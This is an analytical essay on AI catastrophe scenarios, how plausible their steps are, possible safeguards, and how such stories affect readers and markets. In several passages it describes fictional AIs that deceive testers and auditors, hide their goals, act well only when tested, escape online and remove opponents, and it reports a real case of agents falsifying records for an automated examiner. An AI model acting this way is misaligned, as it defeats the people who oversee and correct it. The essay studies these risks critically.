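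An AI disaster can be sudden even if AI progresses slowly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the stock market's flash crash of 2010 as a small precedent for gradual loss of control. Prices collapsed within minutes, after a move to automated trading that had taken years. Officials in Slopworld and Artificial Escalation likewise have years to notice how much they have delegated, but only minutes to act once the crisis starts.

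Neither of these two stories fits Clarke and Martin's classification, because no AI takes over, but they are not marginal cases. A survey that Clarke and Martin cite asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. On average, they gave about half the probability to three kinds of takeover and about a quarter to war and misuse.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of control that covers all six stories. People are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. So they can lose control when AI disrupts their lives badly enough, even if no AI gains control. A tenant in Slopworld who can't get rid of the mould has lost a little control to a chatbot that has no goals of its own. The definition is so broad, however, that such losses are common, and a story can meet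 it long before a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, and that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a more important one.

The stories also differ over whether better AI makes things worse. Turry, Friendlyface, Critch's companies and the machines that deceive every auditor in Christiano's economy all have to be very capable, while Slopworld depends on AI that is bad at its job. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore makes the first four stories somewhat more plausible and Slopworld less so, and hardly affects the plausibility of Artificial Escalation.

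### When small harms add up

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this with an accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Turry is clearly decisive, like the paperclip maximiser. The calendar assistant is accumulative, because no single postponed meeting does much harm.

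*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how such harms could make each other worse. In a polycrisis, several crises together do more damage than they would separately. Suppose a country's engineers can repair eight major failures a month. They could keep up with six a month caused by cyberattacks, or with six caused by accidents involving automated equipment. But if both happened, four failures a month would go unrepaired, and after a year the backlog would be 48.

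AI could also reduce the country's capacity to respond. Bales suggests that unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Dealing with one harm uses up people and money needed for another, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people may fail to act because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst effects. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong. Slopworld is the story that most resembles this.

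Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. Effects that reduce harm may also be large. For example, a dramatic accident can lead to strict regulation, which may then prevent other harms too.

Small disasters can protect a society or weaken it, depending largely on whether people find out what caused them. After a plane crash, investigators recover the flight recorder and airlines change their procedures. If the seller can blame saboteurs, as Vastum does, or if AI systems write the incident reports, people suffer the disaster without learning from it.

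Kasirzadeh's two categories don't quite fit Christiano's economy, Friendlyface or The Production Web. In all three, the machines slowly accumulate power, but most people become richer or more comfortable until near the end, so somebody watching for a gradual decline in living conditions would see nothing wrong.

Bales describes this possibility separately, as systemic control loss, and argues that a hostile AI could more easily take over a society already in this state. The AI would start with more power, and people would be less able to agree on a response, so a machine much weaker than Turry might succeed.

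### From dependence to permanent loss

The least convincing step in most of the stories is from depending on a machine to permanently losing control of the future. Suppose a city lets AI run its water supply, and the last human operators retire. Training new operators takes six months, and the city has enough stored water for two weeks. It can't switch the AI off today, but it can keep the AI running while it trains operators, then switch it off. This is expensive, but the dependence is permanent only if something prevents the training.

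The obstacle differs from story to story. Friendlyface would talk the mayor out of the idea. In The Production Web, businesses would move to a rival city that hadn't spent the money. In Christiano's economy, the mayor would see perfect reports and have no reason to begin. In Slopworld and Artificial Escalation, war would break out first.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what a story must explain to reach a permanent outcome. They distinguish three such outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. A temporary loss of control doesn't count as the third, however much people have delegated, because there must be no realistic way left to restore their influence. Failing to restore it by a particular date doesn't prove that restoring it is impossible.

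The paper concludes that several routes to severe harm deserve study, but that evidence for one step doesn't by itself support the steps after it. It is a conceptual analysis without experiments or probability estimates, but it provides a useful standard for judging the stories' endings.

Turry's ending meets the standard because nobody survives, but the story assumes that Turry's plan never goes wrong. Artificial Escalation is less clear. The film's makers estimate that a nuclear winter could kill two in three people. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but more people would survive than were alive in 1950. Whether they could rebuild would depend on how much food, knowledge and government remained.

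In Slopworld, employers had replaced many of their experts before the war, which is a good reason to expect a slow recovery. But the survivors can relearn skills from books and from the experts who are left.

"A Friendly Face" stops before the disaster is complete. By then the assistant persuades or removes everyone who opposes it, so a permanent loss of human control is plausible as long as the assistant never makes a serious mistake. In "The Production Web", the defended factories explain the disaster better than the missing oxygen does, because they prevent people from taking back the land and water they need.

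Researchers can at least test whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies that would help them resist human control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and a model's ability to copy itself without help. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability.

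Six of the eight properties got the same grade. Studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to understand and use facts about themselves and their circumstances. This would be reassuring about Friendlyface, which has to recognise a test to behave well in it. However, this result was the most sensitive of the eight to the scoring method, and the review covers only models available up to mid-2025. In the more recent OpenAI incident, the agents that falsified records for an automated examiner seemed somewhat aware of their situation.

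None of the studies got a high rating for how well its results would apply to real use. For the most dangerous abilities this may never change, because responsible researchers won't let a model escape just to find out whether it can. Uuk and colleagues also excluded passive loss of control, so their verdict is relevant to Turry, Friendlyface and the end of Christiano's story, but not to whether people can become permanently dependent on AI that isn't resisting them.

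### Measures that would break the chain

Each step in the common sequence offers a chance to stop the story, but no single measure stops all six.

| Step | Measure | Stories it would probably stop | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | Test the product against the people it would replace before dismissing them | Slopworld | The products in the other stories would pass |
| Earned trust | Plant known errors so that users practise overruling the machine | Artificial Escalation | Friendlyface could correct the planted errors and keep its goal hidden |
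| Wider delegation | Agree on limits that apply to every company | The Production Web | Turry needs only an hour online |
| Lost ability to check | Keep staff able to do the work without AI | Slopworld, and Friendlyface if companies start early | Nobody ever knew how to do some of the work in Christiano's economy |
| Shock or threshold | Make dangerous actions slow or reversible | Artificial Escalation, and the war in Slopworld | Turry's attack happens everywhere at once |

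Testing is probably the cheapest of these measures. A builder who compared the chatbot's plans with an architect's would notice the missing boiler room before anyone lost a job.

Airports already plant errors by using software that occasionally adds images of weapons to the X-rays of harmless bags. This keeps security staff alert and shows who misses them. A nuclear command centre would have to limit this to exercises, since a false alarm in the live system could start a war.

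Limits on delegation are often permissions. An AI system might be allowed to read records but not change them, for example, or to recommend a payment but not make it. Such a limit can fail if the reviewer approves everything, as the finance chief does whenever Friendlyface asks permission. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that reviewers need enough information, skill and time, and a real ability to refuse. In The Production Web, the limits would also have to cover every competitor.

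Competition also affects whether organizations can keep their staff in practice at working without AI. A hospital that worked without AI one day in 30 would give up about 3% of the benefit and would know that it could cope in an emergency. Most hospitals could accept that loss. A company in Critch's story might lose its customers over a 3% disadvantage, although Christiano would expect such a company to survive for a long time.

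Slowing down dangerous actions would help most in the two nuclear stories. If neither country could launch until its officials had checked a warning by other means, the escaped balloons would drift away and the commanders might reach each other by telephone. Each government would risk losing some missiles in a real attack while it waited. A delay wouldn't help much in The Production Web, where the damage comes from thousands of ordinary purchases and no single action looks dangerous enough to stop.

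None of the five measures would reliably stop Turry. For sudden takeovers, Chin places the main safeguards before anyone has built such a system, for instance halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Stopping development is harder to justify when the danger is a gradual loss of control, because people want capable AI for good reasons. Most safeguards against gradual loss of control therefore apply after the AI is built, and involve how companies and governments use it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

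Christiano's economy is the other story in which none of the five would clearly prevent disaster. The best protection against it is probably a check that developers keep out of training, but this works only while people can understand what the check finds.

Preparing to recover from a disaster helps in several of the stories, but it is hard to judge how well such preparation works. Suppose there are 100 equally likely disasters, and people would recover from 90 of them. A new safeguard prevents 80 of those 90, along with two of the ten that would be permanent. People would then recover from ten of the remaining 18, so the recovery rate falls from 90% to 56% even though the number of permanent disasters falls from ten to eight.

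Measures can also interfere with each other. Spare copies of an AI system keep a hospital running when one copy fails, but engineers have more to shut down if the system itself is the danger. Several checks that rely on the same model may all miss the same fault. An international authority strong enough to restrain every company in The Production Web would itself hold a great deal of power, and Bales counts extreme concentration of power among the routes to catastrophe.

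## How much probability a detailed story deserves

Adding a detail to a story often makes it easier to believe, even though it can never make the story more likely to come true. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a suspension could also happen without an invasion.

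Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The chance that A and B both happen can't be greater than the chance of A, a rule that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* as perhaps the simplest law of probability. People break the rule because they judge how typical an event seems instead of considering all the ways it could happen. An invasion is a typical reason for superpowers to stop talking, so a forecast that includes one can seem more likely than a forecast that gives no reason.

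Each forecaster saw only one of the two questions, so none of them could have caught the mistake by comparing the answers. Similarly, readers of a catastrophe script read about Friendlyface taking over, and nobody asks them to compare the chance of that with the chance that some AI system takes over in some way. Lengthening the directors' conversation in the mountains made "A Friendly Face" more convincing and, strictly speaking, less probable.

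In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky advises readers to notice every "and" in a prediction and lower their estimate each time. The forecasters should have cut theirs to a quarter or less. Asking how likely the two countries were to suspend relations for any reason might also have helped them.

### Seven likely steps

Suppose a script has seven steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of getting through the first two is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. It falls to 51% after three and 21% after all seven. A reader could correctly judge every step likely and still be wrong to expect the ending. The ending would have a 48% chance if each step were 90% likely, and less than a 3% chance if each were 60% likely.

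Even 80% per step may be too high. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them publicly a year later. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. If each step in a seven-step script had the same 48% chance of fully coming true, the whole script would have a chance of about 0.6%. This comparison is harsh, because a prediction fails if the event happens a month late, while most scripts would work just as well with a delay.

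The same multiplication can make almost anything look improbable. Suppose a nervous traveller from Leeds to Rome lists seven things that have to go right, such as waking up on time, catching the train and getting through security. If the traveller gives each one an 80% chance, the chance of reaching Rome comes out at only 21%. But nearly everyone who sets out for Rome gets there, because each step is much more than 80% likely to go right, and someone who misses a train can usually catch the next one.

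A sceptic who divides an AI disaster into steps can make both of these mistakes. Turry escapes during an hour on the internet, but Tim Urban thought it would have found another way out without that hour, so the sceptic should estimate the probability that it escapes by any route. Each estimate should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. If Friendlyface has already fooled its testers, its customers and a court, people are evidently worse at supervising AI than they had hoped, and the next failure is more likely than it looks today.

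### Extinctions that would make dull films

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom suggested another reason to distrust a gripping scenario. People get many of their ideas about the future from films and novels, so a future that makes a good story seems familiar, and they mistake familiarity for realism. He called this good-story bias. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and no other civilisation takes its place. This may be much more probable than human heroes fighting off an invasion of monsters, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

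Correcting for this bias can make the future look more dangerous. Suppose someone puts the risk of a dramatic extinction at 5% and the risk of a dull one at 1%. After reading Bostrom, this person might lower the first figure to 3% and raise the second to 4%, which increases the total from 6% to 7%. Bostrom thought the correction might well raise the total, because people hardly consider the dull possibilities.

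Most of the six scripts are good stories in his sense. The head of MegaAI's safety team resigns and warns the public, and the last machines in Slopworld fail because of escaped balloons. A real disaster might come with no such warning and no irony. The Production Web is the closest to a dull extinction, since it has hardly any characters and its companies slowly use up the farmland. But being dull doesn't make it likely, because most things that never happen would also make poor films.

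A simpler reason people might underestimate the risk of extinction is that nobody has experienced it. *Cognitive biases*, a paper on how people judge global risks, compares this with floods. People who experience regular small floods tend to treat them as the worst that can happen, and people protected from small floods by dams build houses on the flood plain. The small AI incidents of 2026 could similarly mislead people into expecting later ones to be about the same size.

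### Ten unlikely stories

A critic can show that each story is improbable without showing that a catastrophe is improbable. Suppose there are ten stories, each with a 2% chance of coming true, and that whether one happens doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 18%.

But stories about AI are rarely independent. Turry, Friendlyface, Christiano's economy and The Production Web all depend on very capable AI that pursues something people don't want. If such AI never exists, none of the four can happen. The table shows what happens when ten stories share a premise like this. Each story still has a 2% chance overall, and the stories are independent of each other if the premise is true.

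| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance of each story if it is | Chance that at least one story happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 4% | 17% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 4% | 50% | 4% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% |

The chance that at least one of the stories happens can't be higher than the chance that the premise is true, however many stories people write. If the premise has a 10% chance, an eleventh story would add less than a percentage point. Evidence about the premise matters much more. If researchers learned that it was true, the chance that at least one of the ten stories would happen would rise from 9% to 89%.

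Even its author considers Slopworld very unlikely, but it adds more to the total probability than another story like Turry would, because it depends on AI being bad at its job. Artificial Escalation also works without a misaligned goal, so someone who rejects the premise of the other four stories still has to consider it.

But the arithmetic doesn't show that any story deserves its 2%. A skilled writer can invent ten plausible disasters about almost any technology. There are also many ways to stop a disaster. If ten institutions each had an independent 20% chance of stopping it, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. Those chances might not be independent, though, because rescues can share a premise too. For example, they might all require somebody to notice the problem, and nobody notices it in the economy Christiano describes.

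### Finding one story that works

A story with a tiny probability can still be useful for testing whether an abstract worry makes sense. If nobody can describe a single coherent way for AI to cause a catastrophe, the worry may depend on a confusion. AI Impacts gave this as the first of its five purposes for collecting vignettes.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* is an unusually careful attempt at such a test. Its author noticed that many people had written about why an AI system might have bad goals, but few had explained how it would defeat humanity. Writers often just asserted that it would, and relied on advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or an ability to persuade anyone of anything. The essay rules out all three. Its AI is no better at manipulating people than the best human con artist, but it thinks fast, remembers everything and plans well. The author concludes that it could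 still be dangerous.

He concludes only that such a machine is possible, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He also gives the machine a harmful goal from the start, so his vignettes can't show that a useful product would acquire one. The narrow conclusion is still helpful, since a reader who had rejected AI risk because nanotechnology sounded absurd would need another reason. Yudkowsky had warned against "burdensome details", but Nintil also quotes a reader who complained that nanotechnology was one in Yudkowsky's own example of an AI takeover.

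Some people reply that the test is unfair. A weak player can be sure of losing at Go to the program AlphaGo without being able to predict its moves. Someone in the tenth century who tried to list every way to cool a room would not have thought of air conditioning. If AI becomes much more intelligent than people, they may be unable to describe the route it would take, and that inability would not be reassuring.

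The essay's answer is that people now know the laws of physics fairly well, which leaves far fewer surprises like air conditioning. A machine competing with humanity would also need resources and protection, and people can foresee many of the ways it might get them. This is reasonable, but it makes the test less decisive. Finding a coherent story shows that the worry isn't confused, unless the story contains an impossibility nobody has spotted. Failing to find one is only mild evidence of safety, and it becomes weaker the more intelligent the imagined machine is.

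### What happens when people see a list of causes

Psychologists have found that people usually judge an event more likely after reading a list of ways it could happen. They seem to count each way as another piece of evidence. This is a reason to be wary of any collection of catastrophe stories, since the sixth may raise a reader's estimate even if it depends on the same premise as the first.

Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), found that the effect reverses if the list includes a probability for each cause. In one experiment, they told all 376 participants that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. Participants then rated the likelihood on a slider without numbers, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56 among those who read that a single kind of flea was responsible, and 61 among those who read about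 seven kinds. A third group read about the seven kinds along with a probability for each, such as 8%, and their average was 48.

Adding a cause can lower people's estimates even though it makes the event more likely. Some participants read that a medicine gave 70% of people a headache because of one protein. Others read about the same protein and a second one that caused headaches in another 0.001%. The second group rated a headache as less likely, at 6.9 out of 10 compared with 7.5. Karmarkar and Kupor think small probabilities lead people to consider why the event might not happen, and that people then combine these thoughts more by averaging than by adding.

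A careful writer who gives ten stories a 2% chance each may therefore leave readers with an impression closer to 2% than to the combined 18%, while a writer who gives no figures may frighten them too much. The simplest remedy is to state the total as well, but the flea experiment shows that this isn't always enough. The study is a limited guide to AI risk because its participants knew the total and saw every cause, and nobody knows either for AI. A story also affects readers more than a list of fleas does. Researchers have therefore run experiments with stories about AI too.

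### Predictions, warnings and illustrations

How much a wrong detail counts against a story depends on its author's purpose. Urban wrote about Turry to illustrate an argument, the Future of Life Institute made its film as a warning, and Christiano said that his story wasn't his forecast. Urban's argument is no weaker if no company ever sells a handwriting machine. But an illustration shouldn't get much credit for details that happen to come true, either. Personal assistants did arrive in 2026, as predicted in "A Friendly Face", but this tells us very little about whether those assistants have hidden goals.

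Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took the greater risk of making predictions in *AI 2027*. They called their scenario a "best guess" and their goal "predictive accuracy", but added that the scenario was one of many possible futures. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. The story then splits into one ending where companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity, and another where they slow down and things go better.

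Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected all this in 2027. They later explained that they had considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought it 50% likely to have happened, were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spread the remaining 43% over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029.

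Writing a scenario one step at a time can create a related problem, because the story can be too fast even if its author judges every step correctly. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a two in three chance of taking six months and a one in three chance of taking two years. An author who always chooses the most likely next event will finish the story in two years. But the chance that all four steps take six months each is only about 20%, and the average total time is four years.

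### How AI 2027 has done so far

Other scenarios that gave dates have had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that Kokotajlo's 2021 post *What 2026 looks like* could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, but a co-author of AI 2027 wrote that verdict. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) left that prediction open and found AI revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The revenue grade was fair but went out of date within months, because OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July.

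The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, has graded AI 2027 more thoroughly. These are some of the predictions that people have been able to check:

| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
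| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that personal agents would struggle to attract users while programming agents began to transform programming. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also says this prediction held up well.

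By August the estimated pace had risen to 70% to 90%, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The AI Futures Project considered the scenario's chapter on early 2026 very accurate and the one on China in mid-2026 less accurate. The scenario's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though the group wondered whether it had chosen a poor measure. In October Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he had checked.

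The most surprising update is the latest, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from November. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, putting reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model. In February, the speed-up from AI had been one of the scenario's worst predictions.

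Their forecasts have changed with the evidence. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group's model at the end of 2025 predicted superintelligence in 2034. In November 2026 everyone who wrote the update expected that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down. These are different milestones, but the change is still large. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

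The grades also depend on how the authors calculated them. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that the score for how much AI speeds up research was only 17% mostly because they had changed their minds about the size of the speed-up, not about how fast it was growing. The score of about 80% for company finances averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations. The authors chose the measures and did most of the grading themselves, though they published their misses.

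Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the scenario's narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". That now looks too harsh for the chapters on programming, revenue and AI research, though it may still be fair to how the story ends. The scenario has one ending where people survive and one where they don't. Both follow from the same early history, so even perfect predictions of revenue and benchmarks would support them equally. The scenario's good record is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but the steps from there to human extinction are still untested.

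### How to read a catastrophe script

A reader can check any of these stories in four steps:

1. List the events in order, and cross out every detail that could change without changing the ending.
2. Mark the events that carry the conclusion, meaning those without which there would be no catastrophe.
3. For each of these, ask what would have to be true, how anybody knows it, and whether some other event could take its place.
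4. Look for the step that the author passes over in one sentence.

The story of the calendar assistant would reach the same conclusion without the ports, the three weeks or the calendar itself. The conclusion depends on three events: nobody notices that the assistant keeps postponing arguments, officials don't discuss the outbreak in any other way, and the disease then stops the supply of power and food.

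The first is fairly plausible, because each postponement comes with a believable excuse and each organisation sees only its own calendar. The second is weak, because any of the officials could make a phone call. An author could fix this by having the assistant screen their calls too, but would then need to explain why nobody talks in person.

The third goes from an epidemic to the end of civilisation in a single sentence, in which power stations and food depots fail one after another because their emergency planners are ill. That would take a disease much worse than Covid, which left most power stations running, and the story never gives this disease's death toll.

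## What the stories do to readers, markets and AI models

Few people check a catastrophe story step by step, so it may change what readers think about AI whether or not the steps are plausible. Investors read such stories too, and developers train AI models on much of what people publish, including stories.

### Do stories change readers' minds?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a vivid scenario on people who work in AI. He emailed about 1,090 of them, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short text and rated the statements again. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four texts:

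- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell
- an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, for comparison

People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

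The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. They were also professionals, and many had presumably already made up their minds.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Both before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded.

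| Heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups are small. The 60% of newcomers is nine people, and the 20% of experts is two. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could only move in large jumps.

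The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. Perhaps the experts had heard it all before. The cases of Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have got more out of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to tell.

There was no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker clearly wanted them to. The audience was also unusual, since its members had chosen to attend and their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The event was a talk and a debate, so it is only indirect evidence about stories.

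### Stories about the reader's own life

Better experiments exist on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. Users answer questions about their circumstances, then the system writes an opening and suggests a few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

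The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read a story by an expert, or to use the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. This table gives the difference that co-writing made, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
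| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.54 would put the average co-writer above roughly 70% of the people who read the expert's story, and a difference of 0.16 would put them above about 56%. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

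Both topics felt much closer to participants afterward, but only the satellite security experiment changed opinions much. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firm views about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. If they are right, a catastrophe script could probably change opinions more in 2015, when Tim Urban wrote about Turry, than it can now that AI is in the news every day.

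Concrete details both helped and hurt. The 14-month wait in the science story was the second most common answer both when people were asked what had worked and when they were asked what hadn't. Someone who wrote about satellites found the result "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a story personal, because the expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured, which is a very different plot from a delayed appointment. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so it isn't known whether the changes lasted.

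### Reagan and two films from 1983

A story can have a large effect by persuading one powerful person, such as a president. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

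This claim holds up fairly well for computer security, though not for nuclear weapons. Specialists had been warning about the problem since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The film brought an already known problem to the attention of someone who could order it fixed.

The case for *The Day After*, which shows Kansas during and after a nuclear war, is weaker. Reagan saw it in October 1983, about six weeks before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". People often credit the film with leading him to the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but he had proposed eliminating them in 1981. In the same diary entry, he also concluded that the United States needed a deterrent, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan supposedly sent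 the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, but Meyer has since called that story a myth.

The film may well have deepened Reagan's fear of nuclear war, but briefings on American war plans that autumn deepened it too, and a treaty was unlikely until Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Nobody can know what Reagan would have done if he had not seen the film.

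### A memo from June 2028

In February 2026 a story about AI seemed to move share prices within a day. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional financial memo dated June 2028. CitriniResearch, James van Geelen's research firm, worked out the idea with Alap Shah and published the memo on Sunday, February 22, calling it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The AI agents in the memo do what their makers promise. Companies use them to replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, then spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. The people who lose these jobs had driven about three-quarters of Americans' discretionary spending, according to Fortune (2026). They take gig work, and their competition for it lowers wages there too. Other businesses lose customers and automate to save money.

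The damage then reaches the banks. Clients write their own software with AI instead of paying for subscriptions, so software companies default on their loans. Homeowners with excellent credit records can no longer afford their mortgages. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38% from its peak. The economy still produces a great deal, but the income goes to whoever owns the computers. The memo calls this output "Ghost GDP".

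The plot resembles the early chapters of Critch's The Production Web, but with a financial crash instead of human extinction. It doesn't require any AI system to have a misaligned goal.

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or less than 2%. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, blames the memo for the whole fall, and for drops of nearly 13% at IBM, 9% at the investment firm KKR and 6.6% at the delivery company DoorDash. FXStreet, in *The Citrini report* (2026), notes that traders were suddenly citing the memo as the cause, but asks whether the fall was really about AI.

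Donald Trump had also announced a higher global tariff that weekend, and Anthropic had just explained how Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old computer language that is important to IBM's business. The COBOL news explains IBM's fall better than a story about 2028 does. The memo is a more plausible cause of the falls in DoorDash and KKR, because it predicts trouble for delivery apps and private lending. It probably caused some of the selling in companies like these, but nobody can say how many of the 821 points were due to it.

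The memo could lower share prices even if investors didn't believe its story. Suppose they had given no thought to a 38% crash, and the memo persuaded them it had a 3% chance of happening. The expected loss is 3% of 38%, or about 1.1%, so shares should fall by roughly that much even though investors still think a crash is very unlikely. A bad day on the stock market is therefore weak evidence that people found the memo convincing.

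### Citadel Securities replies

Two days after the memo appeared, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). He begins by noting that unemployment was 4.28% and that employers were advertising 11% more jobs for software engineers than a year earlier. He also mocks the idea that anyone can foresee job losses years ahead when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead.

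Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the rest of the argument in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. New technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when it improves fast. Automation would also push up the price of computing power. If an AI system does a job for $20 an hour and a person costs $40, a company will automate. But if every company automates at once and the price of computing power triples, the AI system will cost $60 an hour and the person will keep the job.

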